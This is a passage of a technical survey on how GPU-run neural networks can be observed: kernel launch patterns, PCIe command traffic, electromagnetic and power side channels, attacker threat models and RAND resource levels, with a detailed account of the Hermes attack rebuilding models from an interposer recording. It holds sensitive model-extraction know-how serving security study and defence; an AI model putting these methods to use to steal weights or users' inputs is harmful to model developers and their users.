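# Physical and privileged access channels for observing GPU workloads

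## How a model runs on a GPU and where its activity shows

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations, and most large networks run on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does thousands of small calculations at the same time. A company may deploy a network in a customer's camera or car, on a server in a client's building, or in a cloud provider's data center. If the company wants to keep the model secret, it needs to know who can watch it run and what they could learn.

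*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) cites an estimate that training models on the scale of GPT-4 costs over $100 million, and adds that a model tuned on medical records or customer data can retain pieces of that data.

An observer might want to learn a model's architecture, parameters, inputs or outputs. The architecture is the network's layers, their types and sizes, and the connections between them. The parameters, also called weights and biases, are the numbers the network learned in training. The inputs are whatever users send in, such as a photograph or a written prompt, and the outputs are the model's answers. The company has the most to lose from theft of the architecture and parameters, while its users have more reason to worry about their inputs and outputs.

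### One request, from the framework to the result

An inference is one use of a trained model to produce an answer. It begins on the CPU, the computer's ordinary processor. *Programming Model*, a chapter of NVIDIA's guide to its CUDA platform for GPU computing, calls the CPU and its memory the "host" and the GPU and its memory the "device". CUDA programs always start on the host.

Developers normally write the model in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The framework lists the model's layers and their sizes explicitly, so anyone who can read the program's files or the host's memory can copy the design. The framework passes the arithmetic to NVIDIA's libraries. According to *InferNet* (Anwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), cuBLAS usually handles matrix multiplication and cuDNN usually handles convolution, the operation in which an image model slides a small filter across a picture. The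 library then selects one or more kernels, which are programs that run on the GPU.

The CPU works out what each layer requires and sends the GPU the kernels and the commands to launch them, but not the layer type, as Zhu, Cheng and colleagues explained in *Hermes Attack* (2020). A profiler, a developer's tool that reports kernels and their durations, can list the kernels and their launches.

The driver, the software that operates the hardware, comes next. Most of NVIDIA's driver is closed-source, but Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, recovered its commands on a server with an NVIDIA A40 GPU. The driver writes commands into a buffer in host memory. It adds a short entry with the buffer's address and length to a queue, then writes to a GPU register called the doorbell. The GPU fetches the commands over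 PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and a separate GPU, and executes them in order. A final command makes the GPU write a preset value to memory so the host can detect that the work has ended. The GPU can also write a timestamp in nanoseconds.

A device on that link can record these exchanges. According to *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019), an observer can learn from them when each kernel launches and completes, and therefore how long it ran, as well as the size of every copy between the two memories.

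The model's data uses the same link. The parameters normally cross it when the program loads the model, and then stay in GPU memory. Each request sends an input across and brings a result back. Yan and colleagues found that the driver on their system packed transfers under 24 KiB into the command buffer itself. For larger transfers, the command contained only addresses, and a separate copy engine moved the data. A prompt of a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), stored as eight-byte numbers, takes about 8 KB, which is under that limit, so a user's text could be included among the commands.

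How much activity the link shows also depends on the software version. The CUDA Graphs feature launches a whole sequence of kernels together. For a chain of 2,000 kernels, Yan and colleagues counted 45,476 bytes of launch commands under CUDA 11.8 and 2,216 bytes under CUDA 13.0, and the newer version rang the doorbell only once. NVIDIA made the change for speed, but it also leaves much less for someone watching launches to count. The GPU still has to receive a description of the graph in an earlier upload.

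On the GPU, each kernel spreads its work over many processing units called streaming multiprocessors. These units read the parameters from GPU memory through two levels of cache and write intermediate results back. A probe on the memory bus would record the address and time of each access and whether it was a read or a write. The chip also draws power and gives off electromagnetic radiation. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) explains that both depend on the operations and the data. The final result goes back to the host.

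An integrated GPU sits on the same chip as the CPU, so there is no PCIe link between them to tap. Zhu and colleagues note that such GPUs are common in phones and embedded systems. NVIDIA's Jetson boards are one example, and *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) assumes that anyone who has such a device can open it and put a probe next to the chip. Integration therefore removes one place to observe the GPU, but it is used in products that outsiders can physically obtain.

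### Why layers leave signatures

The connection between layers and kernels is easy to see in a language model. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, listed the kernels in Qwen-2.5-7B, a public model that consists mostly of 28 blocks of the same design. For every output token, each block rescales its input, runs three matrix multiplications to prepare for attention (the step that relates the current token to earlier ones), performs attention, and multiplies again. It then runs a group of larger multiplications, called the feed-forward part. The software merges some of these steps, so each block needs about ten kernel launches. Three more kernels at the start and end bring the total to about 283 launches per token.

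Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each have 32 blocks and come to about 323 launches. The number of times the launch pattern repeats is a better clue to a network's depth than the total, because Chen saw 8 to 12 launches per block depending on the model and the software. A network with 28 blocks of 12 launches makes more launches than one with 32 blocks of 8. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator that predicts inference speed, relies on the same regularity. It multiplies the GPU time of one layer by the number of layers and adds the time for the two ends of the network.

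A model's size affects its memory traffic. To produce one token for one user, the GPU reads nearly all the weights, which take up 14.5 GB in Mistral-7B, 15.2 GB in Qwen-2.5-7B and 16.1 GB in Llama-3.1-8B. It also reads the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the tokens so far. The cache grows by 56 KB per token in Qwen and 128 KB in Mistral, because the two models differ in their number of layers and in the layout of their attention step. An observer who could measure this growth would learn something about the model's design without seeing any of the stored values.

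Time per token is a rougher guide to which model is running than bytes read. With 2,048 tokens of context on an H100, a data-center GPU, Chen measured 16.1 milliseconds per token for Llama and 18.2 for Mistral, though Llama has more weights to read. Sessions with the same Qwen model in that setting ranged from 17.0 to 20.6 milliseconds, a wider gap than the one between Llama and Mistral. This is partly because a fast GPU spends much of its time waiting for the CPU to launch the next small kernel. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that in tests with 1,000 output tokens and kernels launched one at a time, the GPU was running a kernel less than half the time. The pauses would help an observer see where one kernel stops and another starts.

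Layer sizes also affect how a kernel divides its work. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) profiled four public models on an H100 and recorded how many thread blocks (groups of threads) each kernel launched. The kernel for the combined multiplication that prepares attention launched 96 blocks in Llama-3-8B, where the result has 6,144 columns, or 64 per block. In Qwen3-14B it launched 132. These counts did not change with context length or with the number of requests served together (up to eight were tested).

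But Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B both launched 80, though they are very different networks, so a single number can narrow the list of possible models but not identify one. Another kernel would distinguish these two, because Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token to 8 of 128 specialized sub-networks and needs a separate kernel to do so. The main attention kernel is less helpful because it launched 132 thread blocks, one for each multiprocessor on the chip, whatever the size of the problem.

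Anwar and colleagues' profiles show a clear contrast between two models. GoogLeNet, an image model, spent 32% of its GPU time in a single convolution kernel, while RoBERTa, a language model, spent 45% in two matrix-multiplication kernels. They claim that each combination of layer type and size corresponds to a specific kernel, but this is too simple as a general rule. Hu and colleagues found that cuDNN could choose among seven ways to compute a convolution, and that one layer could turn into more than ten kernels. TensorRT, the NVIDIA software that Horvath and colleagues used in *BarraCUDA*, times alternative implementations and keeps the fastest.

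The size of the input also affects which kernel runs. Language models process the prompt in a phase called prefill, then produce the answer token by token in a phase called decode. Siavashi and colleagues saw the library use a different version of the same multiplication in each phase. When the server had already stored most of a prompt from an earlier request, prefill resembled decode. An observer therefore has to relearn the mapping from layers to kernels whenever the GPU, software version or workload changes.

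A few kernels account for most of a model's running time. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that the five most time-consuming kernels took more than 90% of prefill time and more than 85% of decode time. A trace (a series of measurements taken while the model runs) can therefore miss many of the small kernels and still cover most of the computation.

### Content, metadata and side channels

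Content is the data itself, and metadata is its size, address, order and timing. All four targets exist as content somewhere in the machine and also affect the metadata.

| Target | Where the content is | What the metadata can show |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Model files and framework data on the host | Repeated kernel patterns, launch sizes, memory traffic |
| Parameters | The link during loading, then GPU memory | Their total size, but not their individual values |
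| Inputs | Host memory, the link, GPU memory | Length of a prompt, from copy sizes and prefill time |
| Outputs | GPU memory, the link, host memory | Length of an answer, from the number of decode steps |

The timing of the attention kernel can reveal the length of a conversation. *lm-Meter* (2025), a study of language models running on users' own devices, found that this was the only decode kernel that slowed down as the answer grew. The timing doesn't reveal the words, but length alone may be useful to someone who already knows what kinds of request to expect.

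Encryption protects content but can leave metadata exposed, so Hu and colleagues assumed they could not read the data and limited themselves to memory addresses. Power and radiation fit neither column of the table, because they are not the data but still vary with the values the chip is processing. They can therefore carry information about individual parameters that sizes and timings do not.

A side channel is a by-product of a computation, such as timing or radiation, that reveals something about it. The idea comes from cryptography. *Side-Channel Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, still defines the attack as one that exploits information leaking from a cryptosystem through its timing, power use, or electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) applies the definition to AI models, where a side channel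 is any observable effect, beyond the intended inputs and outputs, that tells an outsider about the model's execution. An encryption key is short, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out, but a network may have billions of parameters, and recovering a handful of them does not produce a working copy.

An observer who reads weights from an unencrypted link has the data itself and needs to find the weights and decode their format. With a side channel, the observer has to infer the secret from indirect evidence, and the inference can be wrong. Writers in the field often blur this distinction; Anwar and colleagues, for example, count PCIe snooping among the side channels. The broader term "observation channel" covers any route by which an outsider can watch a GPU workload, whether through a by-product or a direct view of the data. The distinction matters in practice because encrypting the link would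 stop direct reading but might do nothing to hide the timing.

### What the architecture is worth

Parameters are valuable because, together with the architecture, they are the model. The architecture alone is useful in two ways. First, it helps someone imitate the model. A copier can train the weights of a substitute, but training does not determine how the layers should be arranged. Hu and colleagues argue that without knowing the arrangement, the copier has to try candidate designs one after another, which takes a great deal of computing.

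The other is the design of adversarial inputs, such as images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model misclassify them. An attacker who cannot see inside the target model usually prepares these inputs on a substitute and hopes they also work on the target, which is more likely when the two architectures are alike.

Both advantages shrink when the architecture is already public. Many companies now fine-tune an open base model, meaning they train it further on their own data. Siavashi and colleagues got the layer counts and widths for all four of their models from configuration files that anyone can download. To learn the architecture of a product built on an open model, an observer only has to identify which base model the company chose.

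Anwar and colleagues argue that attackers have less need to extract parameters when the core of the model is already available, and that identifying the base model becomes the natural goal. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues instead look at the weights that fine-tuning changes. With low-rank adaptation, a common method, these are a small subset of the model's weights, so a thief has far fewer to recover.

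Which view is right depends on what the attacker wants. Knowing the name of the base model is a good start for preparing adversarial inputs. It is little help to someone who wants the behavior the company paid to add, because that behavior is in the tuned weights. If a developer designs its own networks and publishes nothing about them, the architecture is still a secret worth protecting.

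## Who the attacker is and what access they have

A threat model describes what an attacker can reach, what they can do and what they already know. Two attacks on the same GPU are hard to compare if the attacker has physical access to the machine in one and only an account in the other. Most published attacks on GPU workloads start from one of seven positions, and one person can hold more than one of them.

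### Seven positions

A remote user reaches the model only through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests over the internet. They can't touch the machine or install anything on it. They can read and time the answers, and repeat requests until they reach a rate limit or can't afford more. Outsiders might still infer part of a new model's architecture from its outputs and response times, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organization RAND.

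An attacker near the machine has no account on it and can't open the case, but can bring an antenna close or hold a sensor to a cable. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) assumes that passwords and file permissions protect the host and that the attacker gets no closer to the GPU than its power cable. *DeepTheft* (2023) mentions earlier work that recorded radiation from several meters away.

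In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues recorded a consumer graphics card through glass from one meter away. For their tests at 25 centimeters, they first removed the glass casing, which a visitor to an office could hardly do. An attacker nearby can keep recording until someone notices the equipment, but doesn't control when the model runs or on what input.

An end user who owns the device can open it, remove the heatsink and put a probe over the chip. They can also fit an interposer, a device that sits in a bus or memory socket and copies the signals passing through. Their great advantage is time. Mohammadi and colleagues report that *BarraCUDA* recorded around 15 million traces over 10 days while repeatedly feeding the device known inputs. The owner may still be unable to log in or read the files if the manufacturer has locked the software.

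A data center technician, or any employee of the organization that houses the machine, can touch the same parts but has to work on equipment that other people are using. *Kraken* notes that a probe over the chip is far less stealthy than an antenna, and that a card without its heatsink may overheat and shut down. An interposer or a hidden probe could stay in place after the technician leaves. The survey *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital employee who installs a probe on a portable ultrasound machine. A technician with no account on the service can't choose the inputs and has to work with whatever its users send.

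A co-tenant is another customer whose program runs on the same GPU or server as the victim's. They can install and rerun anything inside their own allocation, but can't touch the hardware or enter the victim's environment. They observe the victim indirectly, through slowdowns in their own program when the victim's program is using the same cache or processing units.

How much the two customers share depends on the cloud operator's settings. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) compares three NVIDIA options. Multi-Process Service runs several programs at once without the memory separation needed by customers who don't trust each other. A virtual GPU gives each customer a separate address space. Multi-Instance GPU, which arrived with the A100 in 2020, divides the chip into parts, each with its own cores, memory and cache.

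A local user allowed to profile has an ordinary account on the machine that runs the model and permission to use a profiler and read performance counters (hardware registers that count events such as memory reads). Anwar and colleagues assume this kind of attacker in *InferNet*. Their attack doesn't require root access (full control of the operating system), but it only works where the machine exposes its profiling interface.

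A co-tenant can sometimes become a profiling user. *NeurObfuscator* (2021) describes a cloud attacker "without system privilege" who downgrades the GPU driver to reach the profiling interface. Replacing a driver normally takes administrative rights, at least inside the attacker's own virtual machine, so this attacker has somewhat more power than the description suggests.

An administrator controls the host operating system or the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. A cloud operator's staff can have this access. An administrator can read files and memory, install drivers, use every counter, and restart the workload at will. On an ordinary server, they can copy the model directly.

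Confidential computing is hardware protection meant to keep a workload secret from the machine's own administrator, which makes side channels relevant to administrators. Wang and Oswald set out the usual assumptions for SGX, Intel's version for CPUs. The attacker controls the operating system, the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine). They can launch, pause and destroy protected programs, and they manage memory mapping, devices and CPU scheduling. This makes them well placed to collect timing and other metadata, even if the hardware hides the content.

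The table shows which channels an attacker can use from each position. "Radiation and power" means measurements made with outside equipment. Power readings that software gets from the GPU are grouped with the counters.

| Position | Answers and response times | Radiation and power | PCIe and memory buses | Profiler and counters | Slowdowns from sharing | Host and GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
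| Remote API user | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Person near the machine | With an account | From a distance | No | No | No | No |
| Owner of the device | Yes | Up to the chip | Where exposed | If unlocked | If unlocked | If unlocked |
| Technician or insider | With an account | Up to the chip | Where exposed | No | No | No |
| Co-tenant | With an account | No | No | Own programs only | Yes | No |
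| Local user allowed to profile | With an account | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Administrator | Yes | No | Only through software | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless encrypted |

### Hardware access and software privilege

An attacker can have physical access without privileged access, and vice versa. The owner of a camera with locked software can put a probe on its chip but can't list its files. A cloud administrator can list every file on a server without ever entering the building it is in.

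The *Hermes Attack* depends on this independence. Zhu and colleagues assume that the model's developer has protected the host with secure boot, full disk encryption and SGX, and that nobody shares the GPU. The attacker attaches a recording device to the PCIe link, which was unencrypted, and collects the model as it passes between the host and the GPU, without breaking any of these protections.

Writers in the field often put physical and privileged access on one scale. Anwar and colleagues discuss PCIe snooping and electromagnetic probes under the heading of escalated privileges, though neither requires an account on the machine. *DeepTheft* divides attacks by whether they need physical proximity or access. This groups an attack through a shared CPU cache with one that uses NVIDIA's profiling tools, though the two may need different permissions. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation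 in Untrusted Environments* (2021) does better by treating physical access to the bus and a malicious co-tenant as separate threats.

A company that confuses physical access with privileged access may choose the wrong protection, such as file permissions against an attacker with an antenna or door guards against a dishonest system administrator.

Some attackers have both physical and privileged access. At a small hosting company, the same people may install the servers and administer them. Laboratory experiments also tend to combine the two, sometimes without emphasizing it. In the near-field part of *Kraken*, where the probe sits right at the chip, Horvath and colleagues set the GPU's clock speed themselves. Clock speed is normally set in software, so an owner locked out of the device might not be able to change it.

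### Three deployments

Most of the attacks assume that the model runs on an edge device, on a customer's premises or on a rented cloud GPU.

Edge devices are products such as cameras, drones and cars that run the model locally. Hu and colleagues describe how companies commonly train one network in the cloud and ship the same copy in every device. An attacker can buy one device and open it to extract the network, even if this ruins the device. They can then use the network to attack all the others. Hu and colleagues chose a machine with a separate CPU and GPU because, in 2019, most cars with level 3 automation (the car drives itself under some conditions) used that design.

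Zhu and colleagues consider a model licensed to a customer who runs it on its own premises, for a fee of, for example, a million dollars a year. Their attacker is an insider at the customer's company who wants the model without paying. This person has a technician's access to the hardware and nearly as much time with it as an owner would have. As a legitimate user, they can also send the model any input they like. The developer is far away and has to rely on the protections it built in before delivery.

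A developer that rents a cloud GPU is a customer using someone else's machine. Other customers can be co-tenants, and the operator's staff can be administrators. Outsiders normally can't get near the hardware, so Anwar and colleagues consider bus tapping and probes infeasible in a typical cloud. The operator does have physical access, and Horváth and colleagues count cloud providers among the attackers who could measure a chip directly. However, the employees who can enter the server room often don't have the administrator passwords.

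### Methods, inputs and preparation

A passive attacker only observes, while an active one interferes with the machine to make it reveal more. Hu and colleagues' extraction is entirely passive. Active methods include disturbing the chip's voltage, clock or temperature, and Mohammadi and colleagues note that these methods often leave signs a defender can detect.

An attacker doesn't always need physical access to interfere with a GPU workload. *DeepTheft* describes an earlier attack that could slow the victim's progress from one layer to the next, which gave the attacker more samples of each layer. Wang and Oswald write that attacks that induce errors in GPUs often use software controls for voltage and frequency.

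An attacker may also know the inputs, choose them, or do neither. Hu and colleagues need no particular inputs to extract an architecture, and choose inputs only afterwards, to test altered images on the victim. Extracting parameters is more demanding, and the standard assumption is that the attacker knows the exact input values.

*Kraken* shows how much it helps an attacker to choose the network's inputs. In the small image network that Horvath and colleagues attacked, each sum they targeted combined four weights of 8 bits each. An attacker trying to recover all four at once has to consider 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. If the attacker sets three of the four inputs to zero, only one weight affects the sum, leaving 2⁸, or 256, possibilities.

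This doesn't transfer directly to language models. A user can choose a prompt's words, but the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, so the user can't set individual numbers to zero. Horvath and colleagues suggest that an attacker might force the values with something as elaborate as a laser, but concede that this may not be very practical.

An attack also depends on how many traces of the same secret the attacker can collect. Weights stay the same between runs, so an attacker can combine thousands or millions of traces, but a private input may pass through the model only once. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a security camera, which never records exactly the same frame twice, so the attacker gets only one trace of each frame.

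Most attacks also have a preparation phase, in which the attacker runs known models to learn what their traces look like. This usually requires a GPU like the victim's. The attacker in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* needs their own matching GPU and framework, and *NeurObfuscator* assumes that an attacker can buy another copy of an off-the-shelf device. Zhu and colleagues used models with known layers to build a database that maps kernels to layer types. After that, they needed only one image to pass through the victim model.

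How closely the attacker's GPU matches the target's can greatly affect accuracy. Anwar and colleagues identified every model correctly when they had complete profiles from the same kind of GPU, but their accuracy was only 75% when they prepared on one GPU and attacked another. Even with a matching GPU, an attacker has no examples to learn from if a company invents a new type of layer and keeps it secret.

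Many attacks identify the victim's model by choosing from a fixed list of candidates. Anwar and colleagues used 90 candidates, and the earlier attacks they compare with theirs used between 5 and 20. A reported accuracy means little without this number, because a random guess is right 20% of the time with 5 candidates and about 1% of the time with 90. Such a classifier also normally picks a model from its list even when the victim's model isn't there. Hu and colleagues' method is more open-ended because it identifies layers one by one and assembles the network from them.

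### A taxonomy of physical attacks

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), by Horváth and colleagues, classifies 27 studies of physical side-channel attacks by what the attacker wants to learn. The attacks have three requirements in common: the attacker must be close to a device without countermeasures, be able to record and analyze its power use or radiation, and have an identical device for preparation. What else the attacker has to know depends on the goal.

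| Goal | What the attacker may need to know | How they analyze the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Size and values of the inputs | Read patterns from a few traces; fill gaps from common designs |
| Parameters | Size and values of the inputs; architecture; sometimes the chip's design | Test candidate values against many traces |
| Inputs | Size of the inputs; architecture; sometimes the parameters | Test candidate values, or read features from signal strength and timing |

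Differential power analysis is a statistical method for testing candidate values. The attacker guesses a weight's value, calculates how much power the chip should use if the guess is right, and checks how well the prediction fits the recorded power use. They repeat this for every possible value and keep the best match.

In every parameter attack in the survey, the attacker either was assumed to know the architecture or extracted it first. Parameters and inputs depend on each other in a nearly circular way, because an attacker needs known inputs to find the parameters, and the most exact way to recover inputs requires known parameters. A device owner can get around this by running their own inputs to find the parameters, then spying on someone else's inputs later. Someone who is only near the machine has no easy way to get either one first.

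Horváth and colleagues also tested an attack that requires no knowledge of the network's architecture or parameters. They recorded the radiation emitted while a network recognized handwritten digits, and trained a classifier to tell from the radiation alone which digit the network was processing. The classifier was right 88.6% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The attacker learns only the category of the input, not the image, and still needs labeled traces to train the classifier.

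All the architecture attacks also assumed common designs, such as square convolution filters. When Horváth and colleagues compared a 1×4 filter with a 2×2 filter, the traces looked almost the same apart from a slight difference in timing, so an attacker who expects square filters could easily mistake the first for the second.

They also simulated errors in extracted parameters. A copy of the small image model MobileNet needed a 99.94% match with the original weights to keep its accuracy above 77.8%. The best extraction method they knew of reached 99.75%.

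The survey provides little evidence about GPUs, since only 6 of its 27 studies used one. The others used CPUs or FPGAs (chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after purchase). Of the six GPU studies, five extracted architectures, *BarraCUDA* extracted parameters, and none recovered inputs. None of the 27 studies attacked a transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Kraken* has since begun to fill that gap, though Horvath and colleagues call their work on language models exploratory.

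The taxonomy also omits profilers, co-tenants and administrators because it covers only passive physical attacks. It treats "physical proximity" as a single capability, so an antenna across a desk falls in the same class as a probe on a bare chip.

### Ranking attackers by resources

Money, skill and time affect what an attacker can do from any of the seven positions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), based partly on interviews with 32 experts, ranks attackers by these resources in five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). Each level describes the resources behind a single operation. The 2026 report on algorithmic insights uses the same definitions.

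| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
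| OC5 | 1,000 people with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each level includes the capabilities of the levels below it. The seven positions aren't cumulative in this way, since an administrator can't do everything a device owner can. Insiders fit the scale awkwardly for the same reason. Disgruntled employees have far less than a million dollars to spend, but RAND puts them in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal group.

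Side-channel attacks are one of 38 ways to steal weights on RAND's 2024 list, and the experts interviewed disagreed about them more than about most of the others. The experts agreed fairly well on what attackers up to OC3 could do, but much less on OC4 and OC5. The successor report, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026, extends the list to 44 and covers techniques and design knowledge, including architectures. It includes facilities shielded against emanations among the measures for the two highest security levels, so RAND appears to treat radiated signals mainly as a concern for organizations that expect a state to target them.

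RAND's assessment and *Kraken* may seem at odds because they cover different settings. RAND is concerned with the largest models, which have terabytes of weights and run on well-guarded servers. In *Kraken*, university researchers and their colleagues used an antenna and a software-defined radio to pick up signals from a consumer graphics card running a small language model, and they had full access to the machine.

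The budgets in the table are also a poor guide to what a particular tool would cost an experienced attacker. RAND notes that state agencies build capabilities once and use them many times, so later operations cost much less than the first. An agency that already has a working interposer for a common server would pay for little more than getting someone into the server room.

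## Reading the traffic between CPU and GPU

A separate GPU gets everything it works on from the host, and on most machines that traffic goes over PCIe. Wang and Oswald point out that NVIDIA's Grace Hopper systems are an exception, because they connect the CPU and GPU with NVLink-C2C instead. A recording of the PCIe link that starts before the program loads its model can contain the model's architecture, parameters, inputs and outputs.

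### What the packets contain

PCIe carries data in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds details such as an address and a length, and often a payload of up to 512 bytes in the format Zhu and colleagues describe. When the GPU needs something from host memory, it sends a read request with a numbered tag. The host answers with one or more packets that contain the data and the same tag. Weights, prompts and commands can reach the GPU as replies to its own requests, while results travel from the GPU to the host.

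*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) lists five kinds of data that a CUDA program exchanges with the GPU: user data (including the weights), kernel code, kernel arguments, the settings for each launch, and the queues that hold the GPU's next commands.

An observer who can read kernel code, launch commands and their arguments can tell which kernel ran, on which data, and where its output went. The layer type never crosses the link, but the compiled code of each kernel has to. Zhu and colleagues found that every launch command includes the address of that code in GPU memory. The arguments include the addresses of the kernel's inputs, outputs and weights, and often settings such as the size of a convolution filter.

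### An interposer, a peripheral and a probe

Three ways of watching the link between CPU and GPU expose different information, but papers on GPU security often treat them as one. Hu and colleagues present a probe on the interconnect and a device with direct memory access as alternative routes to the same information. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) groups devices together in the phrase "a PCIe interposer or rogue peripheral".

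A PCIe interposer fits between the GPU and its slot, and a protocol analyzer attached to it records the signals and decodes them into packets. The observer gets every packet on that link, in both directions, with its timestamp. The main limit is storage, because a busy link fills the analyzer's memory within seconds. The Hermes attack used this kind of equipment and recovered entire models.

A peripheral with direct memory access (DMA), such as a network card, can read and write host memory without the CPU's help. A malicious one would have to request data from whatever memory the machine lets it reach. It couldn't see the GPU's packets in transit, because each PCIe link joins only two ends and the peripheral and GPU are on separate links. The memory it can reach could include the weights while they are in host memory, or the buffers where the driver writes its commands. The peripheral could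 read these at any time, but it would miss anything the host overwrote between two reads.

Most servers also have a unit called an IOMMU, which can restrict each peripheral to certain parts of memory but does not protect against an interposer. Hermes used an interposer, so it does not show that a peripheral can steal a model.

Jain and colleagues started with a copy of the GPU's own memory and rebuilt models of up to 11 GB from it in about eight hours. They assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture and had at least one correct pair of input and output to check against. It is less clear how an outsider would get the copy. They say they used a technique from earlier work called TunnelS, which involves a modified NVIDIA driver, but that work appears to be about covert communication between programs that share a GPU. The experiment shows how easy it is to interpret a memory dump,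 but not whether a plug-in device could obtain one.

Holding an electromagnetic probe near the link would be the least invasive method, since the probe wouldn't have to touch the connector, but also the most difficult. The link in Jain and colleagues' machines can carry 32 GB per second in each direction over 16 lanes, or about 16 billion bits per second on every lane. A probe would pick up several lanes at once, and an eavesdropper would have to separate their signals before decoding a packet. PCIe also scrambles its bits to avoid repetitive patterns. This isn't encryption, because the scrambling rule is public, but the eavesdropper would have to stay synchronized with the scrambler.

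A limited search of preprints found no experiment that recovered PCIe content from emissions alone, though one may have appeared elsewhere. *A Survey of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2019) cites measurements of the signal from individual processor instructions and of leakage from processors and their memory. Probe attacks on GPUs generally measure the chip itself, and Gu and colleagues rightly class them as attacks on the GPU hardware rather than the link. Even telling a busy link from a quiet one could be difficult, because an active PCIe link keeps transmitting filler when it has no packets to send.

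### How Hermes rebuilt a model

Zhu and colleagues released *Hermes Attack* as a preprint in 2020 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. Their attacker is an insider at a company that licensed the model and knows nothing about the model's layers. The attacker fits an interposer on the unencrypted link between CPU and GPU and runs the model on an image.

NVIDIA doesn't document the format of its GPU commands, so the preparation phase was mostly reverse engineering. Zhu and colleagues copied their own data to the GPU and searched the recorded packets for it, which showed them what a copy command looks like. They identified launch commands similarly, by launching kernels with arguments they had chosen.

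The database of kernels and layer types came from running known networks, listing their kernels in order with NVIDIA's profiler, and matching this list to the launches on the link. The database also records where each kernel's arguments contain settings such as filter size and stride (how far the filter moves at each step). These positions differed somewhat between GPUs.

In the online phase, the attacker runs the victim model on one image and records the traffic. The packets must then be sorted, because PCIe may split one reply among several packets and doesn't guarantee that replies to different requests arrive in the order of the requests. The attack uses the tags to match replies to requests, then puts the replies in the order in which the GPU sent the requests.

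Zhu and colleagues then discard most of the packets. For a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the oldest of the three GPUs produced 1,077,756 data packets, of which around 20,000 were useful. Across their experiments, they report that 1% to 2% of packets were useful. They attribute the rest to initialization, synchronization and similar signals.

That share probably reflects how small the networks were. On the two newer GPUs, the image network VGG16 produced only 13% to 17% more reply packets than the digit network, though it has over 27 times as many parameters. Most of the traffic must have come from starting up and running the software, whatever the model. With a language model of many gigabytes, the weights would make up far more of the traffic during loading.

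The attack draws a graph of the network from the remaining commands. Each kernel launch is a point, and a line joins two launches when one reads what the other wrote. The attack then looks up the layer type for each point in the database. The lines depend on memory addresses rather than launch order, so the method also works on networks with branches and shortcuts.

Recovering the parameters takes more tracing. A layer often reads its weights from a copy that the GPU made internally, so the attacker has to work backward from the launch to the copy, and from the copy to the original upload. The software also reuses addresses, so the attacker has to track how long each piece of data stayed valid.

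For very large uploads, the command doesn't state the size. Zhu and colleagues calculated it from the dimensions of the layer. The number of weights in a convolution layer is

filter width × filter height × input channels × output channels,

and there is one bias for each output channel. A layer with 3×3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels therefore has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights and 64 biases. An error in the architecture would make this calculation wrong, which is one reason the attack recovers the architecture first.

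Zhu and colleagues tried the attack on three NVIDIA GPUs: a GeForce GT 730, a GTX 1080 Ti and an RTX 2080 Ti. They targeted the digit network, VGG16 and ResNet-20, which is an image network with shortcuts between its layers.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of copies | Reconstruction time (GT 730 / 1080 Ti / 2080 Ti) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% | 5 / 8 / 11 minutes |
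| VGG16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% | 17 / 11 / 12 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% | 6 / 9 / 10 minutes |

Every copy scored the same as its original on 10,000 test images. Matching scores don't prove that the copies were exact, because two networks can have the same accuracy and still disagree on individual images. But the attack read the weights as plain numbers from the link rather than estimating them. This is a large advantage over power or radiation measurements, where small errors in the recovered weights can ruin a copy.

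The copies differed from the originals in two harmless ways. They lacked dropout layers, which switch off random parts of a network during training and do nothing afterward. They also sometimes had a separate layer for a step that the original included in the layer before it.

The 5 to 17 minutes cover only the processing of the recorded packets. They exclude the reverse engineering, which was most of the work, as well as opening the machine and fitting the interposer. Anyone who already had a database for the right GPU and software could skip the reverse engineering.

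### From small image networks to language models

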